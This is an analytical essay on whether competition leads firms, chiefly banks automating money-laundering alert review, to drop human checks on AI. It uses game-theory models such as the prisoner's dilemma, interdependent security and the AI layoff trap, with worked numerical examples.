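# Competition among firms that adopt AI and the loss of human checks

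## Adopting firms and the people who check their work

Banks, manufacturers, hospitals and accounting firms employ people such as compliance officers, quality inspectors and auditors to find errors and misconduct before they do damage. AI systems can now take over part of this work at lower cost. A firm that replaces its checkers keeps the savings, but if a missed error also hurts rivals or the public, the firm bears only part of the damage. Each firm may therefore cut checks that all of them would be better off keeping. How serious this problem is, and whether standards, agreements among firms or law could prevent it, depend first on what the checkers do and what replaces them.

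Banks use software to detect possible money laundering. It monitors payments and raises an alert when one fits a suspicious pattern. An investigator reads the alert and either closes it or reports the customer to the authorities. Most alerts are false alarms, which makes the work expensive and dull. *AML/CFT Regtech*, a 2023 collection of case studies from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes how one bank reduced this work. "Bank B" trained a machine-learning model on the outcomes of past reviews. The model gives each new alert a risk score, which also reflects factors such as how recently the customer opened the account and whether the bank has reported that customer before. The system closes any alert that scores below a set threshold, and no investigator reads it. The system closed about 7% of alerts this way, and each investigator's daily workload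 fell by one to three hours.

Bank B kept two safeguards. Staff checked a sample of the closed alerts, and every closed alert stayed dormant for 90 days, during which certain conditions could reopen it. Few reopened, which gave the bank confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an alert about a real launderer counts as correctly closed if it is left out of the sample and meets none of the conditions.

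A bank that uses AI to close alerts about possible financial crime has to decide whether a person should still read each one. Reading them all would use up the time the AI saves, but if nobody reads them, the bank is relying on a score. This choice matters more than it did in 2023 because the tools now do far more than score. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) places responsibility for AI-influenced decisions on senior management and boards, which is compatible with either choice about who reads the alerts.

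### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that builds AI models. A deployer, or adopting firm, uses AI in its own operations. The two are often at opposite ends of a supply chain. In May 2026, the banking-software company FIS (2026) announced an agent, software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for investigating money-laundering alerts. Anthropic develops the underlying model, Claude, and FIS supplies the agent. BMO and Amalgamated Bank, which were to be among the agent's first users, are deployers. Anthropic and FIS shape what the agent can do, but BMO decides how many investigators it employs and what they must read. One company can hold both roles. Bank B was a developer because it built its model in-house, and it acted as a deployer when it decided which alerts its staff could skip.

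Discussions of competition in AI usually focus on developers. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 24 risks, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or state-like actors. Competition among firms that adopt AI falls outside that definition and works differently.

Many more companies deploy AI than develop it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, sorted the world's 100 largest listed companies by role and counted 96 deployers and 13 developers of general-purpose models, with some companies in both groups. The imbalance is greater among companies outside the top hundred. The same study cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 22% of all American businesses used AI by August 2026. A promise among a handful of chief executives could cover most of the leading developers but would cover almost none of the deployers.

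Firms that deploy AI use it to provide other products. A developer that skips safety tests gets a new model to market sooner, and its customers can see the gain in the product. But when a bank cuts back its review of alerts, it spends slightly less to provide the same accounts and loans, and its customers don't notice the change.

Its rivals notice little either. Saeri and colleagues observe that outsiders, including regulators, cannot see directly how a company manages its AI risks. Bank examiners are an exception because they review monitoring programmes, but competing banks have no such access. In published reports, 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to link a measure to the risk it addressed. A bank that kept a person on every alert would struggle to prove it publicly, and would not know whether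 its rivals had done the same.

### Who checks, and what they can stop

An oversight role is a job whose purpose is to find and stop errors or misconduct. How close such a job is to the work determines what the person doing it can stop.

| Position | What people there examine | What they can stop | Who relies on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality checks within operations | Single items: a batch of parts, a loan file, an alert | That item, before it leaves the firm or the file closes | Customers, and the next team in the process |
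| Compliance and risk functions | Whether the business keeps to the law and to the firm's own limits | A customer relationship, a product launch, a type of transaction | Senior management, regulators, law enforcement |
| Internal audit | Whether the checks in the first two positions work, usually by sample and after the event | Little directly; it reports to the board, which can order changes | The board, and regulators who read its reports |
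| External audit | The firm's accounts and the controls behind them | A clean audit opinion | Investors, lenders, trading partners |

Bankers call the first three positions the lines of defence. The boundaries differ between firms, and AI projects tend to blur them. One bank in the 2026 HKMA paper let its business side, the first line, lead the building of tools to catch money mules (people or shell companies whose accounts carry criminal money), with the risk functions contributing. The regulator favours such cooperation because the business side has much of the relevant knowledge. But this arrangement also means that the people who want a customer's business help design the check on that customer.

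Independence therefore matters most in the later positions. US law already requires banks to have their money-laundering controls tested independently. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes a proposed rule that would keep this requirement and the requirement to designate a compliance officer. Under the proposal, testers are also not to substitute their own subjective judgment for the bank's. On that wording, a tester could object that automatic closing departs from the bank's own risk assessment, but would have less room to object that the bank had accepted too much risk.

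The later positions also depend on the earlier ones. An internal auditor who wants to know whether a bank closes alerts properly can read investigators' notes and ask them for their reasons. If a model closed the alert, the auditor has a score and whatever explanation the bank built around it. Bank B made a tool that shows how the risk factors combine in each score. This helps, but the auditor now has to assess a model instead of a colleague's reasoning, and that requires different training. Cuts at the first position can therefore weaken the third, even if the audit department keeps all its staff.

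### Human checkpoints

Many firms say their AI systems have a "human in the loop", but the phrase is broad enough to include people who train a model without checking its individual decisions. In the HKMA's 2026 description of a digital bank that screens customers' photographs for signs of fraud, the essential human contribution is that expert staff teach the model which images look suspicious. This training is useful, but it doesn't itself give a person the chance to stop a particular account from being opened.

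Here, a human checkpoint is a step that cannot proceed until a person with the information, time, skill and authority to stop it has approved it. A person can lack any one of these four while having the others. An investigator who sees only the AI's summary of a customer, without the transactions, lacks information. One who must clear 400 closures in an eight-hour day lacks time, with only 72 seconds for each. A recruit who has never worked a money-laundering case by hand may lack the skill to see what a summary leaves out. An investigator whose manager routinely overrides objections lacks authority.

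Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a related definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and name four things a person needs to do that: the power to change the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Authority corresponds roughly to the first of these, and information and skill to the second. The third covers attention as well as freedom of action. They give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which more time would not prevent.

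The four requirements of a checkpoint don't include fitting intentions, so an investigator may have everything needed to stop a bad closure and still approve it because the bank pays a bonus for cases closed. The advantage of this narrower definition is that an outsider could in principle inspect all four requirements, while nobody can inspect a motive. The firm and its examiners can at least see pay schemes, which are worth examining wherever a checkpoint seems sound on paper.

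Lawmakers have begun to ask for something similar. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of a money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, lets banks use AI in their decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" in some of them, including decisions to accept or refuse a customer and to raise or lower the scrutiny a customer receives. The article does not mention closing an alert, though leaving a suspect account open could arguably count as a decision to maintain the relationship, which it does cover. On the narrower reading, the law protects customers from being wrongly refused by a machine but does not give the public the same protection when a machine wrongly closes an alert.

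### From assistance to no person at all

"Automating" alert review can mean four quite different changes, and they do not all remove a checkpoint.

In the mildest case, AI assists the checker. As the companies describe them, the agents at FNBO and the one FIS announced work this way, gathering evidence from the bank's systems and leaving the decision to the investigator. This arrangement can still meet all four requirements, and information may improve, since investigators now spend most of their time collecting records from separate systems. The effect depends largely on how the bank uses the hours it saves. If it doubles each investigator's caseload, the investigator may have no more time than before to judge each case, and must now work from a file that another person or software put together.

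AI may instead select the cases that a person sees. Banks C and D in the 2023 HKMA collection were developing models that rank alerts so that investigators start with the riskiest. Ranking alone doesn't remove any human checks as long as someone eventually reviews every alert. But if the bank stops reviewing alerts below a certain rank, only those above it still get a human check. The investigators may not notice any change in their authority, because they still decide every case they are given, even though they no longer choose which cases those are.

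In a third arrangement, the AI closes the alert and writes up its reasons, and an investigator approves the closure. This looks identical to the old process on an organisation chart, so it is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The approval is a real check if the investigator has enough time and access to the underlying records, but at 72 seconds a case it probably is not. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system, as with a stop button that does not work.

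Finally, there may be no person involved. This was true of Bank B's 7% and of the roughly 20% of low-risk alerts that it released automatically in its separate fraud system. The bank checked samples after closure as quality control. These checks could reveal that the model was going wrong in general but could not hold up any given case. How much that matters depends on how easily the bank can undo the step. It can reopen a dormant alert for 90 days, but money from a released payment may be gone within minutes.

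A bank can use all four at once for different classes of alert, so a claim that it "has automated compliance" conveys very little.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about competition among deployers comes down to five steps.

1. Competition pushes firms to cut human checks, because a firm that does so lowers its costs and gains on those that do not.
2. Part of the harm from a missed error is external: it falls on rivals or the public, and not on the firm that missed it.
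3. People at human checkpoints catch errors that their automated replacement misses.
4. So restraint by one firm does not last. It pays the full cost of its checks, shares the benefit with everyone, and either loses ground or gives up.
5. An agreement among firms, or a rule that binds them all, could change this.

Cost gives firms an obvious motive to act as the first premise describes. FIS estimates that American financial institutions spend $35–40 billion a year on anti-money-laundering operations, and it plans to judge its agent on cost per case, manual work saved and review time. None of these measures counts the laundering that the agent misses. The Wolfsberg Group (2025), an association of large banks, observes that the economic barriers to automated monitoring are falling and that banks are adopting it. But adoption alone does not show that competition drives it, because regulators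 are also pushing banks to adopt it. The HKMA tells banks that standing still is not an option. Under the FinCEN proposal, when weighing action against a bank, the bureau's director would consider whether it uses tools such as AI that demonstrate an effective programme. A bank might therefore automate its checks to please a supervisor, or because the new system works better, rather than to keep up with rivals.

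American law comes close to stating the second premise, at least for banks. Congress has told regulators to consider that financial institutions spend private compliance money "for public and private benefit". The victims of a scam may not be customers of the bank that handles the proceeds. The bank does bear some of the damage, through fines and harm to its reputation, and the argument weakens as that share grows. A firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have enough reason to keep any check worth its cost.

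The third premise is the one that progress in AI is most likely to undermine. PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* reports on the monitoring system of Revolut, a financial technology company, and its headline contradicts the premise. A global bank in the HKMA's 2026 paper cut false alarms by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity with an AI system. However, the bank compared AI with the fixed rules that used to generate its alerts, not with the investigators who read them, so its figures don't test the premise. Even if the premise is true, competition that removes human checkers may do no harm on balance, because a person who catches errors that the AI misses may still cost more than those errors do.

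The fourth step follows from the first three only if the saving is large enough to matter in the market and customers can't or won't pay extra for a firm that keeps its checks. It also depends on what each firm would prefer to do if its rivals kept their checks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by dropping its checks whatever its rivals do, but in milder situations it would prefer to keep them as long as its rivals did.

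Whoever writes an agreement or rule requiring human checkpoints has to define them in terms that someone can verify. A signature or a headcount is easy to verify. It is much harder to establish whether the person who signed had the time and skill to refuse, and a firm under cost pressure could keep the signature without ensuring that the signer has either.

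## Why each firm may drop a check that all would rather keep

Whether one firm's restraint can last depends on how much a firm saves by dropping a check and on who bears the harm from the errors that follow. In a made-up example, two rivals, A and B, each employ people to check their work. A firm that drops its check saves 100 a year, but the errors that slip through cause harm averaging 300 a year. The firm bears 20% of that harm itself (60), through fines and lost business. Its rival bears 30% (90), and the other half falls on outsiders.

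If A alone drops its check, it saves 100 and loses 60 through its own errors, so it ends up 40 better off than if both firms had kept their checks, while B loses 90 through A's errors. If both drop their checks, each saves 100 but loses 60 through its own errors and 90 through its rival's, so each ends up 50 worse off than if both had kept them.

| | B keeps its check | B drops its check |
|---|---|---|
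| A keeps its check | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −90, B: 40 |
| A drops its check | A: 40, B: −90 | A: −50, B: −50 |

A does better by dropping its check whatever B does. It gets 40 instead of 0 if B keeps its check, and −50 instead of −90 if B drops it. The same holds for B, so both firms drop their checks and end up 50 worse off than if both had kept them. Outsiders lose 300. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all lose when all defect. A promise from B to keep its check would not change A's choice, because A gains 40 by dropping its own check whether or not it believes the promise.

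### Changing one number at a time

Small changes to the example make it a quite different problem. Each row of the table changes one feature of the original game and keeps the rest the same. Outsiders bear whatever share of the harm the two firms do not.

| Change | Firm that drops alone | Each firm if both drop | Outsiders if both drop | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −50 | −300 | Both drop, and both regret it |
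| The firm bears 40% of the harm | −20 | −110 | −180 | Both keep |
| The rival bears only 10% | 40 | 10 | −420 | Both drop, and both are glad |
| Total harm is 80, not 300 | 84 | 60 | −80 | Both drop, at a net gain to society |
| A lone dropper pays a penalty of 70 | −30 | −50 | −300 | Either both keep or both drop |

If a check costs a firm 100 and dropping it causes 300 in total harm, a firm that bears more than a third of the harm will keep the check out of self-interest. It doesn't need an agreement or a rule. A firm that bears 40% of the harm, for example, would save 100 by dropping the check but lose 120.

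When the rival bears only 10% of the harm, the two firms together gain by dropping their checks. Only outsiders lose, so the firms have no reason to agree to keep the checks. They share an interest in keeping them only if together they bear more than a third of the harm. An agreement among firms is therefore useful only in the fairly narrow range of cases where a firm's own share is below a third and the two firms' combined share is above a third.

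The rival's share is also the hardest number to guess. A bank that misses a launderer may pass dirty money on to other banks, and a scandal at one bank can make customers distrust all of them. But customers may leave the disgraced bank for its competitors, and criminals may leave strict banks for the lax one, both of which help the rival. If these benefits outweigh the harm, the rival gains from the other bank's failures, and the firms have no common interest in restraint.

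If keeping the check would cost 100 and prevent a total harm of only 80, dropping it is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Outsiders still lose 40 for each dropped check, and perhaps somebody should compensate them. Better AI makes such low harm more likely, because it leaves fewer errors for a person to catch.

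The penalty in the last row could come from a court or regulator that judges a firm's care by what comparable firms do. A firm that drops a check while its rival keeps one looks negligent. If both drop it, neither has fallen below common practice and neither pays. This makes the example an assurance game, in which each firm wants to keep its check if the other does and drop it if the other does not, so both outcomes are stable. Both firms would rather keep their checks, but a firm that worries its rival will drop its check may drop its own, because keeping a check alone costs it 90. With these numbers, a firm can expect to do better by keeping its check only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above four in seven, or about 57%.

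People often call both assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas coordination failures, but strictly, the term covers only assurance games. In those, a firm will keep the check if it is confident that the others will, so a credible announcement might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by dropping the check even if it is confident that the others will keep theirs. Preventing this requires changing what the firm gains, for example through a fine, a binding contract or the loss of future business.

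### When one firm's protection depends on another's

The way harm spreads can create an assurance game even without a penalty. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what others do. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London.

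Kunreuther and Heal's two-airline example uses deliberately high probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. If its partner does not screen, it also has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a transferred bag. Screening costs 185. When the partner screens, the airline can pay 185 or face an expected loss of 200, so it screens. When the partner does not screen, the airline's expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so it does not screen. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, at 185 each, than if neither did, at 280 each. But in either case, neither airline gains by changing its choice alone.

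A careless partner reduces the value of an airline's own screening because a plane can blow up only once. In the 10% of cases in which a transferred bag destroys the plane, the airline's own screening has saved nothing. Screening is therefore worth 200 if the partner is careful but only 180 if the partner is careless, so at a cost of 185 it is worthwhile only if the partner is careful.

In the same model, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma if screening costs between 200 and 280. Neither will pay for it whatever the other does, although both would gain if both paid. With these figures, the assurance game covers a much narrower range of costs, from 180 to 200.

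Contagion can make the problem worse. One infected computer can infect all the others on its network, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one's own machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. If the airline figures applied to a network, an owner with 20 unprotected neighbours would pay only about 24 for protection that would be worth 200 if the machine were isolated.

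Firms in an assurance game can escape the bad outcome if enough of them are persuaded to move first. In a more general model, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) describe a "minimum critical coalition", the smallest group whose decision to invest in protection leads everyone else to follow. Such a group exists only for some kinds of risk. It can exist where protection is partial, as with airline baggage, because each airline that takes care makes care more worthwhile for the rest. Where protection is complete, as with a perfect vaccine, each person who gets vaccinated reduces the need for others to do so.

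Human checks at banks could fit either case. A bank that trusts payments from other banks resembles an airline that accepts transferred bags without screening them. A bank that investigates incoming payments itself resembles El Al, which screened transferred bags, and its investigators become more valuable when other banks become careless. In the second case, a coalition of careful banks would, if anything, tempt the remaining banks to relax.

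Another reason to doubt that oversight usually produces an assurance game is that the baggage result holds only if a second disaster adds no loss to the first. Many of the errors that compliance officers and inspectors look for cause losses that do add up. Two missed launderers, for example, do roughly twice the harm of one. If losses added up in the airline example, screening would be worth 200 whatever the partner did, and there would be no assurance game. The game could still arise for errors large enough to end the business, because a firm that has already failed would lose nothing more from a second error.

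Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this point to AI agents in finance. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. In their model, a compromised agent at one institution can spread trouble through a network to others. Each institution decides how much to spend on prevention by considering only the damage its own failure would do to itself, including damage that spreads through the network and comes back. Because it ignores the damage to others, it spends too little, and the shortfall grows with the number of institutions it can reach, directly or through others. In the simplest case, where two institutions pass trouble to each other at half strength, their formula implies that each buys two-thirds of the prevention that would be best for the pair.

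Losses in this model are additive, so an institution's best choice does not depend on what its neighbours do. Nagaraj and Lee therefore call the problem "a pure Pigouvian externality, not a coordination failure". A Pigouvian externality is a cost to others that a tax of the same size could correct. They contrast this with interdependent security, where convening the institutions or tipping them towards a better outcome might work. In this model, no better stable outcome exists. They suggest cutting the links between institutions or imposing a minimum level of prevention.

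The paper's result concerns prevention in the sense of taking away an agent's ability to do irreversible damage, for example with a hard limit on the size of a trade. The paper treats human approval as a separate measure and assumes that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, although a working human checkpoint does. The argument that firms underspend on prevention should still apply to checkpoints, because it depends on who bears the damage and not on which measure would have stopped it. The size of any shortfall is unknown, as the paper's numbers are illustrative.

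### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a similar trap from automation in general. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving in wages. The workers it lays off then have less to spend, and the lost sales are spread over every firm that sells to them. The model has N identical firms, where people perform all the tasks until AI arrives. Each firm then chooses what share of its tasks to automate.

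| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving per automated task, w − c | 0.7 |
| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | The firm's choice |
| k | How quickly tasks become harder to automate as α rises | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's goods | 0.5 |
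| η | Share of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Spending the sector loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |

All the firms sell the same quantity at the same price, so each receives 1/N of whatever customers spend. When a firm automates one more task, it saves s. Fitting the AI into its operations costs kα, which rises with the share it has already automated. Customers' spending falls by ℓ, but only ℓ/N of this comes out of the firm's own revenue. The firm goes on automating until the saving no longer exceeds the costs it feels, that is, until s = kα + ℓ/N. Choosing separately, each firm therefore automates

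α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms chose a common rate together, they would count the whole loss of spending, ℓ, and automate

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference is the over-automation gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

These formulas apply as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. In the worked case, ℓ/N is 0.05, and firms automate 65% of their tasks when they choose separately and 35% when they choose jointly.

In the model's profit formula, a firm gains sα − kα²/2 per task from automating a share α of its work and loses ℓ times the average share that all firms automate. If all seven firms stop at 35%, each gains the equivalent of 6.1% of its original wage bill. If all go to 65%, each gains only 1.6%. A firm that stayed at 35% while the other six went to 65% would end up 2.9% worse off than before AI arrived. If all seven had agreed on 35%, a firm that secretly went to 65% would gain 10.6%. Each firm therefore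 does best at 65% whatever the others choose, even though all of them can foresee the result.

More competition widens the gap. A monopolist would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss of spending itself. With two firms the gap would be 17.5 points. With a very large number of firms it would approach 35 points, and they would automate nearly twice as much as they would jointly choose. Cheaper AI raises both rates equally, so the gap stays the same. AI that produces more than a person in the same task widens the gap, because each firm then also automates to take sales from its rivals. Those gains cancel out when all the firms do the same.

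Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the case without integration costs (k = 0) as an exact prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm automates everything or nothing. If s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, every firm automates everything, although all would earn more by automating nothing. With the spending figures in the table, s is smaller than ℓ only if AI costs more than 65% of the wage, so this version of the dilemma fits expensive AI better than cheap AI. When AI is very cheap, firms without integration costs would choose full automation even if they decided jointly.

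### Why agreements fail in the model

Suppose M of the N firms form a coalition and choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit. They count only the lost spending that falls on members, so they automate at a rate of (s − Mℓ/N)/k. A coalition of five out of seven firms automates at 45%, still ten percentage points above the joint optimum, while the two firms outside stay at 65%.

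By the profit formula, each member of the coalition gains 3.6% of its wage bill, while each firm outside gains 6.6%, more than it would if all seven cooperated. If one member left and the remaining four adjusted their rate, the leaver's gain would rise from 3.6% to 4.6%. So although all five members are better off than they would be with no coalition, each has a reason to let the others form it.

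Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why firms could not sustain the agreement of all seven that would close the gap:

- **Defection pays.** Each member gains by automating more, whether or not the others keep their word.
- **The harm is diffuse.** Each firm does a little damage to every other firm, too little to motivate any single negotiation.
- **Rivals cannot see compliance.** How much a firm automates is an internal matter that competitors cannot observe or verify, so they cannot write a contract on it.
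- **Automation is hard to reverse.** A firm that has paid to automate will not go back, so a threat to punish it afterwards cannot undo what it did.

These reasons are not equally strong for human checks. The first rules out promises but not a contract with penalties, so much of the argument depends on the third. The third is strong for checks, but an agreement could give an independent inspector the access that bank examiners already have. The second matters less in a market with four large firms than in one with thousands. The fourth is probably weaker for checks than for automation in general, because a bank that stops reviewing low-risk alerts can start again next month if it still employs people who know how. Once those people have left, rebuilding the check takes much longer.

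Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it causes other firms, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.30 in the worked case. A firm that pays this tax automates 35% of its tasks (0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05), which is the joint optimum. The government could return the money to firms or spend it on retraining, which would raise η and so reduce the tax needed later. In the model, neither a tax on profits nor a universal basic income would change how much a firm automates. However much the firm automates, the profit tax takes the same fraction of its profit, and the basic income raises customers' spending by the same amount.

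To collect the tax, somebody has to measure automation in each firm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax authority, unlike rival firms, can demand payroll and procurement records. They also accept that a country taxing automation alone might drive it abroad.

### From lost wages to missed errors

In the layoff model, layoffs do harm by reducing consumer demand, not by weakening oversight. A compliance officer who loses her job matters only because she buys less. In the basic model, AI produces exactly the same output as the person it replaces, so replacing her lets no money launderer slip through, and customers cannot leave for a more careful firm. The model therefore cannot show that firms will drop checks that catch errors.

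Even if the argument is right, the effect would be small for oversight jobs. The worked case assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the sector that employs them. Bank investigators do not spend half their pay on banking, and if the figure were 5%, the gap among seven firms would be three percentage points instead of 30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in all the others, so the total harm is larger. That is a fair point, but it means that firms in other sectors would also have to agree to restraint. Seven banks could not protect themselves by restraining one another if most of the lost spending had gone to supermarkets and landlords.

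The algebra can still be useful if missed errors replace lost spending. Let b be the harm a dropped check does to the firm itself, r the harm to its rivals, and o the harm to outsiders. A firm that chooses alone automates (s − b)/k of its checks. Firms that choose jointly automate (s − b − r)/k. Someone who counted everyone's losses would automate (s − b − r − o)/k. For example, if s = 0.7, k = 1, b = 0.1, r = 0.2 and o = 0.3, the three rates are 60%, 40% and 10%. An agreement among the firms could lower the rate from 60% to 40%, but they would have no reason to make the further, larger cut to 10%.

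These formulas do not depend on the number of firms. In the layoff model, more competitors make the problem worse because each firm's share of the loss is 1/N. But a firm that misses a launderer pays the fine itself, however many competitors it has. A fragmented industry may still have weaker checks, for instance because its profits are thin or its regulator is overstretched, but the layoff model gives no reason to expect this.

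The tax also changes, since a charge on every automated task would fall equally on scheduling meetings and closing fraud alerts. A charge aimed at missed errors would have to equal r + o for the particular check. In the opening game that is 240 for each dropped check, which would turn the lone dropper's gain of 40 into a loss of 200. Any charge above 40 would change the firm's decision there, so a regulator would not need to know the exact harm, only that it exceeded the saving. If it did not, the charge would preserve checks that cost more than they are worth.

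Another simplification is that all the firms are identical. Kunreuther and Heal show how differences in cost can split an industry. If screening cost one airline 205 and the other 175, only the second would screen. Similarly, a large bank with a valuable name may keep a check that a small new competitor drops. Whether the large bank can continue to keep it depends on how much business it loses to the cheaper competitor, and neither the airline model nor the basic layoff model includes that loss.

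### Repeated dealing and reputation

Both models also assume that firms choose only once. Real competitors choose repeatedly, and if one firm drops its check, its rivals may later drop theirs. In the opening game, suppose that each firm keeps its check until it learns that the other has dropped one, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops its check first gains 40 a year until its rival finds out and loses 50 a year afterwards. If the rival finds out after one year, dropping the check first is unprofitable as long as the firm values next year's money at more than about 44% of this year's. If the firm values it at 90%, the threat of retaliation deters it even if the rival needs seven years to find out.

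Repetition is therefore a serious answer to the claim that restraint cannot last, at least between two firms. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that most work on interdependent security assumes that the parties do not cooperate, although in practice they protect themselves jointly.

However, the threat works only if firms can tell when a rival has dropped its check. If B never learns that A has done so, B cannot respond, and A gains 40 every year. A firm that wrongly suspects its rival will also drop its own check and set off the collapse that the threat was meant to prevent. The punishment itself harms outsiders, because it means more missed errors. When there are many firms, one defector does less damage to each of the others, so they have less reason to give up a working arrangement to punish it.

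Reputation can give a firm two reasons to keep its checks. Customers may pay more for a firm that keeps them, if they know about them. In the opening game, a premium worth more than 40 a year would be enough to keep the check in place. Customers may also leave a firm after an error comes to light. That raises the firm's own share of the harm and helps push it above one third, but only for errors that somebody discovers and traces to the firm. A defective part that breaks can often be traced to its maker, while money laundering that nobody detects does not hurt the bank's reputation.

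### Competition that raises safety spending

Competition can have the opposite effect if customers and costs respond to safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost an agency money through penalties or damage to its reputation, and the agency can spend money on further training to make them rarer. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

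They do so because fewer accidents mean lower costs per sale, and a firm with lower costs takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. With seven firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a reduction in one firm's costs is worth three times as much to that firm as to the industry. Competition also has a weaker effect in the other direction. Adding competitors reduces each firm's sales and profits, which can lower the amount each spends on safety.

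Tsoy instead attributes the shortage of investment to the developer. Safer training benefits every firm that uses the model, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The firms might all gain by paying the developer to do more, but separate negotiations don't lead to that outcome.

Tsoy's main model reaches a different result from the layoff model mostly because of who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, the adopting firm bears the business costs of all its own accidents and benefits from a rival's. In the terms of the opening game, the firm's own share is 100% and the rival's share is below zero. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies spending on training data, not on people who check. The result is good evidence against a general claim that competition erodes safety, but little evidence that firms will keep checks whose failures mainly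 hurt strangers.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a single firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it against attackers. The model includes harm to people outside the firm. More capable systems tend to get wider access to the firm's data and more authority to act, so a break-in does more damage. When the firm itself faces large losses, it may respond to better AI by using less of it, at least until the AI becomes good enough to justify the risk. This limits the premise that firms will automate whatever they can.

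When part of the loss from a break-in falls on outsiders, the firm deploys more AI than is best for society. Choi illustrates this with an index of deployment on which a firm that faced no security risk would choose 4. A financial firm chooses 1.84, but a regulator who could limit deployment but not control the firm's defences would choose 0.26 if outsiders lose as much as the firm does. The difference is much smaller for a retailer, which chooses 2.62 where the regulator would choose 2.26 if outsiders lose 30% as much as the firm. Choi based the relative size of firms' losses on published figures for the cost of data breaches but assumed the outsiders' losses, so the numbers show how the conclusion depends on harm to outsiders but do not measure that harm.

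Choi considers a firm with no competitors, but accepts in a footnote that rivals which adopt the better system may push a firm to adopt it too, even when the firm would be better off refusing. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models this kind of pressure among investment institutions. In the model, they all keep spending on AI that brings no net gain, because any institution that stopped would fall behind.

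## What it costs to keep people checking reliable AI

The models so far assume that a firm which pays for a check gets one, but human reviewers may not do the checking they are paid for. A manager can see that a reviewer approved a file, but not whether the reviewer read it properly. The more reliable the AI is, the less a reviewer risks by not reading. A firm can therefore go on paying for a human check that it has lost without deciding to remove it.

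### Paying for correct outcomes

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus for every case that turns out to be right. The AI gets a share p of cases wrong. Careful checking costs the reviewer c in effort and catches a share q of the AI's errors. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus with probability 1 − p, because the AI is usually right. One who checks earns it with probability 1 − p + pq. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only pq, so it is worth the effort only if

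bonus ≥ c/(pq).

The table assumes that checking a case costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors.

| AI error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | Bonus needed per correct case | Loss per error at which the firm gains by paying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | $12.50 | $153 |
| 1% | 80 | $125 | $15,600 |
| 0.1% | 8 | $1,250 | $1.56 million |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a dollar's worth of checking is worthwhile if an error costs more than $1,250. But the firm pays the bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every case is right, so it gains only if an error costs it more than $1.56 million. If the cost falls between those two figures, checking is worthwhile but the firm won't pay for it. A firm that bears only a fifth of the harm, as in the opening game, would pay for checking only if the total harm exceeded about $7.8 million.

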